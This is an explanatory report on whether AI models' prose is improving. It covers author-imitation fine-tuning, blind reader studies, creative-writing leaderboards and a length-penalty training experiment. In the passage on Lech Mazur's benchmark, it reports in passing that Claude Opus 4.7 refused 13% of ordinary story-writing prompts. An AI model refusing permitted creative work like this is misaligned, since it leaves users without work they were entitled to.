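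In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarize each passage. They then trained the model to produce each passage from its summary. If the bear story came from one of the books, the model would be given a summary such as "a bear befriends a seal at the beach", and training would make the author's own sentences more likely. This is supervised fine-tuning, so it needs no reward model, judge or rubric.

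The researchers kept the test passages out of this training. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, and the researchers paired it with each of the three human imitations of the same author. The resulting 90 pairs contain only 30 different AI texts.

Three experts and five lay readers judged each pair without knowing who had written what, and the majority decided. The experts were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The 131 lay readers were college-educated people from the United States and Britain. The table shows how often the majority chose the AI text.

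| Question | Readers | Prompted models (%) | Fine-tuned GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | experts | 17.3 | 62.2 |
| Which is better written? | lay readers | 56.0 | 68.9 |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | experts | 28.0 | 81.1 |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | lay readers | 47.3 | 80.0 |

Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs when the models were only prompted, and the AI text in 62.2% after fine-tuning. According to the paper's abstract, lay readers consistently preferred AI writing, but their results before fine-tuning are less clear. They split 56 to 44, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. On style, they leaned slightly toward the human writers.

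### One experiment in two papers

An earlier paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), first posted in October 2025, describes the same experiment, so the two papers' expert results should count once. Both report on 28 MFA-trained writers, 50 authors and 240 pairs of excerpts, and the experts' agreement scores match to two decimal places.

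The revised version of the earlier paper uses a larger group of 516 lay readers, with 19 or 21 judging each pair, and analyzes individual judgments instead of majority votes. This time, readers clearly preferred the prompted models' text on writing quality, choosing it 57% of the time, but they still had no preference on style.

Counting individual judgments also makes the experts look less unanimous. If each expert independently prefers one side with probability p, a majority of three prefers it with probability

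p² × (3 − 2p)

Individual experts chose the human text over the prompted models' text 73% of the time. By the formula, a majority would then choose the human text 82% of the time, close to the reported 82.7%. When the models were fine-tuned, experts chose the AI text 58% of the time, with a 95% interval from 52% to 64%. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the interval accounts for repeated judgments by the same reader but not for the small number of AI texts.

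The paper's headline odds ratios are also easy to misread. On style, it reports a ratio of 8.16 in favor of fine-tuned text, but experts chose the AI text 74% of the time, or about 2.9 times as often as the human text. The ratio is larger because it divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two texts to choose from, the second odds are the inverse of the first, so the result is the square of the ordinary odds, and 2.9 squared is roughly 8. Likewise, the "six- to eight-fold" preference for human writing before fine-tuning means that experts chose it between two and three times as often as the AI text.

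### Good books instead of a reward

GPT-4o is the only model tested both with prompting and after fine-tuning. On writing quality, individual experts chose its text over the human writers' 19% of the time when it was prompted and 58% of the time after fine-tuning. The first figure covers all 50 authors and the second only 30, but that difference is unlikely to explain a 39-point increase.

None of the reinforcement-learning experiments in the earlier sections has a comparable result against human writers. The largest measured gain against human writers therefore comes from supervised fine-tuning on good books, although nobody has yet compared the two methods using the same model and readers.

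The models received little fine-tuning. Each author's complete works came to between 0.9 million and 10.9 million tokens, and the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81 per author. Models trained on the smaller collections did about as well as the others. A few books are unlikely to teach a model English prose from scratch, so fine-tuning probably drew on abilities that GPT-4o already had from pre-training. If so, its usual voice comes partly from how OpenAI trained it afterwards and isn't the best prose it could write.

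Chakrabarty and colleagues also attribute GPT-4o's safe, polite imitation of Tony Tulathimutte to its post-training, and note that the fine-tuned version picked up his ribald vocabulary. But their experiment doesn't show which stage of OpenAI's training created the polite voice. In the open models that Nik Khah and Bahreini tested, supervised fine-tuning was the stage at which prose became more predictable. Fine-tuning can evidently make a model's prose more or less distinctive, depending on the text it learns to imitate.

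Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the experts were less likely to choose a text with a high detector score, but lay readers were not. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between the score and the experts' choices, and all three features that the researchers measured accounted for 25%. Most of what put the experts off is therefore still unidentified, which makes it hard to write into a rubric.

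Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can also work together. Li, Lei and colleagues' story writer and Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's DivLM both learned from published fiction before their reinforcement learning began. But fine-tuning can't fully replace a reward, because imitation training always treats the author's own words as the ideal, while a program that checks mathematics can reward a solution better than any in the training data. The fine-tuned models beat other people's imitations of the authors, but Chakrabarty and Dhillon didn't compare their quality with that of the original passages because readers might have recognized those passages or found them online.

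### What a short imitation leaves out

A 450-word excerpt can reveal a writer's voice, but it doesn't require sustaining a plot. The writers and models also had little to invent, because the summary told them who appears and what happens. A better imitation of Ottessa Moshfegh's account of a phone call is good evidence of a model's sentence-level skill, but not that the model would have thought of the phone call.

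*StoryScope* (2026) examines the choices that this design doesn't leave to the model. It compares about 61,600 stories, written by people and five language models from the same prompts, on 304 narrative features. The models' stories clustered tightly, well apart from the human ones. Even after editing had removed the differences in style, a classifier scored 93.9% at telling human and AI stories apart. Human stories also used rarer combinations of narrative features. Fine-tuning on an author's sentences may therefore improve the prose but leave the stories as conventional as before. Conventional stories aren't necessarily bad, though, and the classifier measures only whether the stories differ.

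The comparison also favored the fine-tuned models in some ways. They trained on an author's complete works, on average 583 times as much text as the prompt contained, while the writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they remembered. GPT-4o may also have seen the original passages in pre-training. The researchers found little overlap in wording between its excerpts and the originals, so copying is unlikely, but having seen the passages could still have helped in subtler ways. People who write well in their own voice may also be poor at imitating others. In an interview after the experiment, one writer said they had treated the task as paid work with limited time.

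Results differed widely between authors. Averaged over all readers, the fine-tuned model's text won on quality 93% of the time for Cheryl Strayed but slightly less than half the time for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee. For Tony Tulathimutte, it won on style 18% of the time. The researchers report that the AI text led on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but seven-eighths of those judgments came from lay readers, so the count is weak evidence of what the experts preferred.

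In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), one of the researchers expects the style result to hold for longer work, because a voice is apparent quickly, but considers coherence over a whole book a harder problem. The closest evidence comes from Gurung and Lapata's early trials, in which readers nearly always preferred the published authors' chapters to the models'. However, those models had not learned any author's style, so the result doesn't show whether the weakness was in the prose or the plotting.

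### Original stories

Readers have also compared original stories, although mostly very short ones. The fantasy writer Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, four by established authors and four by AI. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, the 964 voters couldn't reliably tell which were which, and preferred the AI stories. The newsletter *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* identifies the model as ChatGPT 5 and Lawrence as one of the four human writers. Eight stories are too few to compare models with novelists in general, and 350 words is an unusual length for writers of long fantasy novels.

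Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University compared three stories from literary journals with three similar stories by ChatGPT 4.0, according to The Indian Express's *AI-written stories fool readers just fine. It is knowing that ruins it*. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that more than 1,600 people each read one story, and that readers rated the AI stories higher for quality and found them more absorbing.

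This part of the study wasn't blind, because Sears and Weisberg told participants who had written the story. They sometimes gave the wrong author, which let them separate the effect of the label from that of the text. Participants rated a story higher when it was labeled "human", whoever had actually written it. The preference for the AI stories is harder to interpret because there were three stories on each side, so one dull human story could account for much of it.

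About 900 other participants tried to tell which story was written by AI. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that they were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in the other. Guessing would get 50%, so in the first test most people took the AI story for the human one. Familiarity with AI helped, but people who claimed a literary background did worse than others.

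In the largest comparison, a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite this as independent support for their findings. With that many readers, random variation between them hardly affects the result, but the choice of passages does. FlowingData's *ai or human writing passages* (2026) notes that the quiz used short, isolated passages that need no sustained coherence, and predicts that longer ones would favor human writers.

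One of the human passages came from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*. The quiz used a sentence from it as an example of clunky human phrasing, while the LessWrong post *hot take problems with ai prose* calls that sentence perhaps the strongest in any of the passages. A reader of the novel would have had several chapters to get used to McCarthy's style before reaching it.

In 2026, readers online claimed that three of the five winning entries in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize were AI-generated. Digital Trends reports that a detector supported the claim but a check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. If the readers are right, AI stories can win over professional judges at full short-story length. Until someone establishes who wrote the entries, the case is mainly evidence of how hard it has become to tell AI stories from human ones.

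### Scientific abstracts and opinion pieces

A model has fewer ways to fail at functional prose, because a person usually supplies the content. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5-turbo revise paragraphs from language-technology papers written before ChatGPT. They used prompts that researchers really use, such as "Please polish the following text". Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 original paragraphs with their revisions, with two researchers assigned to each pair.

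The readers preferred the revisions, most strongly for clarity, where their average preference was 0.44 points on a scale that counts a strong preference as 2. The average was 0.25 for how exciting the text was, 0.12 for authenticity and 0.08 for trustworthiness, though the trustworthiness result could be chance. In interviews afterwards, five of the readers generally expressed negative views of AI writing, even though the ratings favored it overall.

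The specialists preferred the model's prose, even though the model was an old one. But the experiment was a pilot, and the researchers picked the pairs from the 10% in which the revision differed most from the original. The model also did best on clarity, which many of the requests had asked it to improve. Nobody checked whether the revised paragraphs still said exactly what the scientists meant.

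Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, tested abstracts of machine-learning papers on 69 readers with some training in the subject. Each paper had three abstracts, which were the original, a version edited by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and one that the same model wrote from the full paper. They conclude that readers rate the edited version most favorably, but that finding depends mostly on the half of the readers who knew which abstract was which.

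Readers who had to guess each abstract's type rated both the edited and fully generated abstracts about 0.8 for clarity on average, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the human ones 0.6. The edited abstracts had the lowest average for trust. None of these differences is large enough to mean much. The readers identified the type correctly in 35 of 98 cases, about what random guessing among three options would give. These blind ratings suggest that a small model's abstracts were about as good as the scientists' own, at least to people who hadn't read the papers.

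Writers also often prefer a model's version to their own. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants wrote an opinion paragraph, then edited an AI version to their satisfaction. They preferred the edited AI version to their own in 63.0% of 4,503 cases. Because they knew which was which and had improved the AI version themselves, this result measures how useful the help was and is weak evidence about which text a stranger would prefer.

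### How much depends on the readers

The results for fiction seem to conflict. Experts overwhelmingly preferred the *New Yorker* stories in 2023, but readers preferred the AI text in Lawrence's test and the *New York Times* quiz. Those two tests used newer models and different human writers, but the choice of readers alone can also reverse the result. In the imitation experiment, where both groups judged the same prompted excerpts, individual experts chose the AI text as better written 27% of the time and lay readers 57%.

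The two groups gave different reasons for their choices. Lay readers praised texts that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. Experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective, the characters' inner lives and particular images. The lay readers also agreed little with each other. When judging the quality of the prompted excerpts, two of them picked the same text only about 55% of the time, so their 57% reflects a slight overall preference among readers whose tastes varied widely.

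Expertise doesn't fully explain the judges' preferences. The same experts went from preferring AI prose 27% of the time to 58% when the training changed, and Miletić and Falk's specialists liked the revised paragraphs. The experts in the imitation experiment also came from a few American programs with similar reading lists, and they were judging one another's work. One of them compared AI's homogenizing voice to the homogenizing effect of MFA programs. They may have initially preferred the human prose partly because it came from their own school of writing.

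The difference between readers matters for reinforcement learning because a reward model learns the preferences of the people who label its training data. Lay readers chose prompted GPT-4o's excerpts over the MFA writers' 62% of the time, so a reward model trained on their choices would tend to score GPT-4o's default prose above the writers', and training against it would do little to change that prose. Experts chose the same model's excerpts 19% of the time, so a reward model trained on their choices would push the policy away from that prose and toward the writers'.

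## Whether newer released models write better

Most experiments described so far trained small or mid-sized research models. The models people use every day come from a few companies that publish little about their training, but outsiders can still compare how quickly these models improve at checkable tasks and at writing.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models reached 94% on it by September 2026. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

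The evaluator METR estimates a model's time horizon on software tasks, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025, that public models now reach up to 27 hours, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

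Both figures measure models against an outside standard, either an answer key or the time a person takes to do the task. The main creative-writing rankings only compare models with each other.

### A year of progress in readers' votes

Arena (2026), the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, bases its creative-writing ranking on users' blind votes. The ratings can be read with the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale:

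P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

The table shows some of the leaders among 425 models on 22 November 2026. The last column applies the formula to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked first.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Expected win rate of Fable 5.2 against it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,525 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,521 | 51 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,518 | 51 |
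| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,498 | 54 |
| 11 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,489 | 55 |
| 14 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1,484 | 56 |

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A year later, the best model available would win about 56% of votes against it, a real but small preference. METR's time horizon grew about tenfold over the same year. The two units can't be converted into each other, but the votes don't seem to show a comparable improvement in writing.

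The votes may hide some progress. Jia, Song and colleagues' annotators reviewed votes from the same site and found that many everyday requests are easy enough that both answers are fine. Surge AI, a company that sells human-rated data, objects that people often spend only a few seconds on a comparison, which favors confident prose and polished formatting. It describes stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there, an error that a reader in a hurry will miss.

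Other errors could instead make a model look better than it is. In 2025 some companies tested several private versions of a model on the site and published only selected scores. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result.

Models from different years can be compared within one edition of the ranking because all the votes feed into the same scale. By that measure, writing has improved a lot since 2023. The original GPT-4 is now 302nd, the first version of GPT-4o (May 2024) is 203rd, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 165th.

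Comparing editions is less reliable. In March 2026, Arena rated its top model at 1,487, plus or minus 18 points. The top rating has since risen by 38 points, but some of that rise could come from the margin of error or from changes in the pool of models. Exact ranks are also uncertain. The ninth-ranked model in March had fewer than 700 votes, and its true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th.

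### Rankings made by model judges

Creative Writing v3, part of a group of tests called EQ-Bench, uses an AI judge instead of human voters. According to CodeSOTA, a site that catalogs benchmarks, each model answers 32 prompts three times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores the 96 texts against a rubric, then compares them in pairs with other models' texts to produce a rating.

Published summaries of the scores can be unreliable. LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* ranks xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking first of 13 models with 1,721.9, a figure from xAI, and a Qwen model third with 87.5%. The first number is a pairwise rating and the second is almost certainly a rubric score out of 100, so the list mixes two scales. It is also out of date, since Moonshot's newer Kimi K2.6 has a rating of 1,808.

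Keeping the same judge makes old and new scores easier to compare, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025 and now ranks much newer models. Surge reports that the benchmark's verdicts agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In one example, the request was for a story about leaving high school for college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One answer had four metaphors in its first five sentences, and the experts preferred the other. The automatic judge marked the metaphor-heavy answer down for "poetic overload" and wordiness but preferred it on all seven other criteria, mostly by wide margins. Surge has a commercial reason to criticize automatic judges, and it doesn't say how typical the 43% is.

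The third ranking comes from the developer Lech Mazur. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the original version, in which each model wrote 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words. Every story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a motivation. Seven language models graded the stories from 0 to 10 on 16 questions. The last scores for this version date from August 2025.

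Mazur's benchmark has since switched to comparing stories in pairs. The new ratings are centered on zero for the models in the pool, so a model's rating can change when the pool does, even if its stories stay the same. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, therefore stopped updating its record of the benchmark. The 2025 grades and the 2026 ratings can't be joined into one trend line.

In April 2026 the new version rated 23 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first with 4.04 at its highest reasoning setting and second with 3.63 at a medium one. Claude Opus 4.7 followed with 3.34, although it had refused 13% of the prompts, and then Claude Opus 4.6 with 3.15. The model judges and Arena's users disagree about several models that both have ranked:

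| Model | Rank by model judges, April 2026 (of 23) | Rank by Arena users, November 2026 (of 425) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3rd | 11th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4th | 7th |
| GPT-5.2 | 5th | 145th |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 7th | 155th |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Pro | 15th | 14th |

The ranks can't be compared directly because the two rankings used different pools, different reasoning settings and slightly different Gemini models. The order is still informative, because the model judges put GPT-5.2 ten places above Gemini, while users put Gemini far above it.

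Surge's own test supports the users' view. Professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other experienced writers made over 5,000 blind comparisons, and Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the first three places. The writers found the version of GPT-5.2 that developers use excellent for emails and marketing copy but weaker on creative tasks. Some of the disagreement may come from Mazur's ten required elements, which suit a model that follows instructions closely, and some probably comes from the biases of automatic judges.

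### OpenAI's GPT-5.2

OpenAI has said publicly that the writing of one of these models got worse. At a developer event in January 2026, someone told Sam Altman, its chief executive, that users found GPT-5.2's prose "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that he said OpenAI had "screwed that up", had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and had "limited bandwidth". He hoped that later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5.

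OpenAI's announcements fit this account. In February 2025, the company presented GPT-4.5 as more natural to talk to and useful for improving writing. Its GPT-5.2 announcement focused on spreadsheets, presentations, tools and code, and mentioned writing only briefly. In *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, Wilkins also cites a reviewer who complained of a flatter tone and worse translation.

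Arena's votes support Altman's admission, but they suggest that writing quality first fell with GPT-5, then mostly recovered with GPT-5.1 before falling again with GPT-5.2. In the November 2026 ranking, GPT-4.5 is 71st. GPT-5, the next major release, is 163rd at its high reasoning setting. GPT-5.1 is 83rd at the same setting, and GPT-5.2 is 145th.

Whether OpenAI then fixed the problem depends on who judges. Mazur's model judges rated GPT-5.4's stories above GPT-5.2's, giving GPT-5.4 a 92% chance of beating another model in the pool, compared with 84% for GPT-5.2. But they had also rated GPT-5.2 highly, and human readers had not. On Arena, OpenAI's best model was ninth in March 2026, and by November no OpenAI model was in the top 15. Altman had promised only to beat GPT-4.5, though, which any newer model ranked above 71st would do. OpenAI may have kept the promise while Anthropic and Google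 moved further ahead.

In a comparison of four ChatGPT models on the same 1,500 prompts, cited in *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026), the newer models also used the word "I'd" much more often. Some readers find that irritating, but how often a model uses a word doesn't measure how well it writes.

### The claim that rewards for code flatten prose

In November 2026 the startup investor Y Combinator published a much broader claim in *Requests for Startups*, a list of companies it would like to fund. One entry is for a company that would build a language model that writes well. In it, Jared Friedman argues that models have become worse at writing as they improved at code and mathematics, and that they sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025. He considers this structural, because the rewards that make models good at code "actively flatten voice and style". He adds that the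 big laboratories will always choose code if they have to choose between code and style.

Y Combinator is trying to attract founders to a market, so it benefits if people believe that the largest companies can't or won't fix their models' prose. The listing includes no data, and its first claim, that models write worse, conflicts with Arena's votes, in which the newest models from Anthropic and Google lead and models from 2024 are far behind. Friedman could still be right that models sound more robotic. People might choose an answer because it has better ideas or follows the request more closely, and still dislike its voice.

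AI Central's *The Literary Failure of Opus 4.8* makes a similar complaint about a single family of models. It criticizes sentences in which the narrator explains a character to the reader, such as one in which a boy notices something "the way he noticed most things". That criticism is fair, but the essay bases its explanation of the cause on Claude models' answers about why they write like this. A model has no access to the record of its own training, and Opus 4.6's answer acknowledged that it was partly a guess.

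The votes are consistent with a temporary decline in that family. Claude Opus 4.6 has a rating of 1,498 and Opus 4.7 has 1,489, a difference that could easily be noise, and neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 appears in the top 15. But Opus 5.5 is in third place with 1,518, so the models did not decline steadily from one release to the next.

### Whether AI prose has become harder to read

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading, which avoids the question of taste. The examples in this table are invented.

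| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Rare word pairs, and words that are hard to predict from the two before them | The bear had tide-fluent paws. |
| Long distances between words that belong together | The bear, after a long swim around the reef with the seal, slept. |
| Object clauses without "that" | The fish the seal caught was small. |
| Three or more nouns in a row | They read the beach visitor safety rules. |
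| Nouns used as verbs | The bear calendared the visit. |
| Things as subjects of verbs that normally need a person or animal | The tide disagreed. |

The texts came from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier in September 2026. They included Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Each of the nine held ten conversations with a simulated user and worked on five coding projects. All 14 together wrote 980 essays on seven school assignments.

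The researchers compared the conversations with film and television subtitles, the coding sessions with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the essays with 2,934 highly rated essays by American school students. All nine frontier models were more likely than people to use rare word pairs and to combine a lifeless subject with a verb such as "bite" or "swallow". In conversation, most of them also put linked words further apart, stacked nouns more often and left "that" out of more object clauses.

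The two findings that hold for all nine models have a narrower basis than the rest. Clark and colleagues had no human figures for them in conversation or coding, only in essays by students in grades 6 to 12. An adult journalist, like the models, would probably use more unusual word pairs than a 14-year-old, so the comparison doesn't show that the models write less readably than a competent adult.

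In a second comparison, which needed no human texts, the researchers translated every sentence into Japanese and back into English. This keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. Rare word pairs, nouns used as verbs and inanimate subjects became less common, so there was usually a plainer way to express the same thing. Translation tends to make any text plainer, but text from the small Llama models and an Olmo model fresh from pre-training changed little. Within the Olmo family, the effect grew from the pre-trained model to the chat model to the reasoning model, whose text changed as much as that of the frontier models. Training after pre-training therefore seems to be responsible.

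The effects were smaller in the essays than in the long conversations and coding sessions. The researchers suggest that many turns of conversation put more pressure on a model to compress its wording. If so, the results apply more to a model explaining its coding work than to a model writing a story. The only fiction in the study was one conversation per model in which the model and the simulated user made up a story together.

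Newer models' writing wasn't always harder to read. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on reading difficulty in 19 of 21 comparisons across the features and settings, and eight of those differences were clearly larger than the margin of error. No readers took part, so it is unknown how much any of these differences would slow a person down.

### How a price on words changes grammar

Clark and colleagues suspect that training on checkable tasks causes the dense style. A program that grades code or mathematics doesn't check whether a person can follow the explanation, and a model with limited space benefits from using fewer words. They couldn't observe a frontier model's training, so they tested the idea on a very small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

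The model's task was to turn a short description of an event into one English sentence. A program checked whether the sentence had the right content, and GRPO trained the model on this reward:

reward = (1 if the content and format are right, otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens

Here λ is the amount subtracted from the reward for each token. Suppose the model can write "the book the professor wrote" or "the book that the professor wrote". Both pass the check, but the first is one token shorter, so its reward is higher by λ. Under the drift penalty, the odds in its favor grow by the same factor as before, e^(difference in reward / β). With β at 0.04, as in the experiment, a λ of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 1.3 and a λ of 0.1 by about 12. If the two versions started out equally likely, the model would end up choosing the shorter one 56% of the time with the smaller λ and 92% with the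 larger.

Without the drift penalty, any length penalty led the models to leave out "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions they had practiced. People use both versions, and tend to keep "that" when the next words are hard to predict. The habit also spread to phrases outside the training, such as "sure that" and "so that". Of four unrelated constructions that also had a shorter version, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only without the drift penalty.

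In runs with neither a length penalty nor a drift penalty, the preference for the shorter version ended anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. Rewarding only correct answers evidently didn't push the grammar in a consistent direction, whereas adding the length penalty did. If something similar happens in large models, the cause is a length penalty, which developers can lower without changing the rewards for correctness. However, Anthropic and OpenAI may not use such a penalty in this form, and the experiment shows only that the mechanism is possible.

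### Laboratories that trained their models on writing

Moonshot, like DeepSeek, has described how its reinforcement learning dealt with writing. It reported in 2025 that it trained Kimi K2 partly through self-critique, with the model judging its own answers against rubrics. This approach resembles Motwani and colleagues' curriculum, but Kimi K2 is a far larger model.

Language models and people again disagree about Kimi K2's writing. On Creative Writing v3 it is rated 1,699, just below the newer Grok 4.1 Thinking (1,722). Arena's users rank its first version 164th, below models from around the same time such as Gemini 2.5 Pro (61st) and OpenAI's o3 (149th). Surge's writers found its business prose competent but its creative writing strained, and quoted the phrase "prognosticative pastry". Self-critique may have taught Kimi K2 to write in ways that language models rate highly. The rubrics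 may also have improved its writing, but there is no version trained without them to compare it with.

Smaller teams have tried building models only for writing. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, report that their creative-writing model outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They argue that general models do poorly because their developers optimize them for following instructions and working as agents. If a small team can beat much larger companies at this, those companies could have improved their models' prose but did not pursue it far enough.

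### Too little effort or conflicting rewards

Altman says OpenAI had limited effort and put it elsewhere, while Friedman says the rewards conflict, so a model that gets better at code will get worse at prose. If Altman's explanation is right, a company can fix its model's writing whenever it decides to, but if Friedman's is right, it has to give up some coding ability or find a different way to train.

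The specialist writing model and the GPT-4o that Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned on novels both show that models can write better than the usual products do. But they don't settle which explanation is right, because a specialist in fiction doesn't need to be good at programming and so could write well under either one.

Altman is in a position to know how OpenAI divided its effort, so his account is more credible than an outsider's guess. But his explanation is also the more comfortable one for OpenAI, since a lack of attention is easier to fix than a flaw in the method.

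Writing quality has risen and fallen within model families, which favors the effort explanation. GPT-5.1 ranks 80 places above GPT-5 on Arena and 62 above GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 is easier to read than Opus 5 by Clark and colleagues' measures, and it ranks third in the creative-writing vote. Companies got these improvements without making their models worse at code. If rewards for code always damaged prose, writing should have declined steadily as coding improved. The leading models on Arena are also among the strongest at checkable tasks, although that partly reflects their size and pre-training, which help with everything.

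Small experiments give some support to the idea that training for writing and training on checkable tasks conflict. When Wang, Shi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, it lost most creative-writing comparisons with the original model. DeepSeek found that R1 got worse at programming as training on the preference reward continued. But Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo models that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks kept nearly all the variety in their stories, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such rewards themselves make style more uniform.

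Both explanations could be right. If a length penalty makes prose denser unless a developer works to counteract it, the conflict is real but manageable. Friedman himself includes both explanations, since he also expects laboratories to neglect style.

A controlled experiment could separate these two explanations. A developer would train several copies of one pre-trained model on the same amount of writing, say 1,000 steps, mixed with anywhere from zero to 10,000 steps of code. Expert readers would compare the stories without knowing which copy wrote them, and programs would test the code. If the stories get worse as code training increases, the rewards conflict; if they stay equally good, the usual problem is that writing gets too small a share of the training. Repeating the experiment without a length penalty would show whether any damage comes from checking answers or from the penalty.
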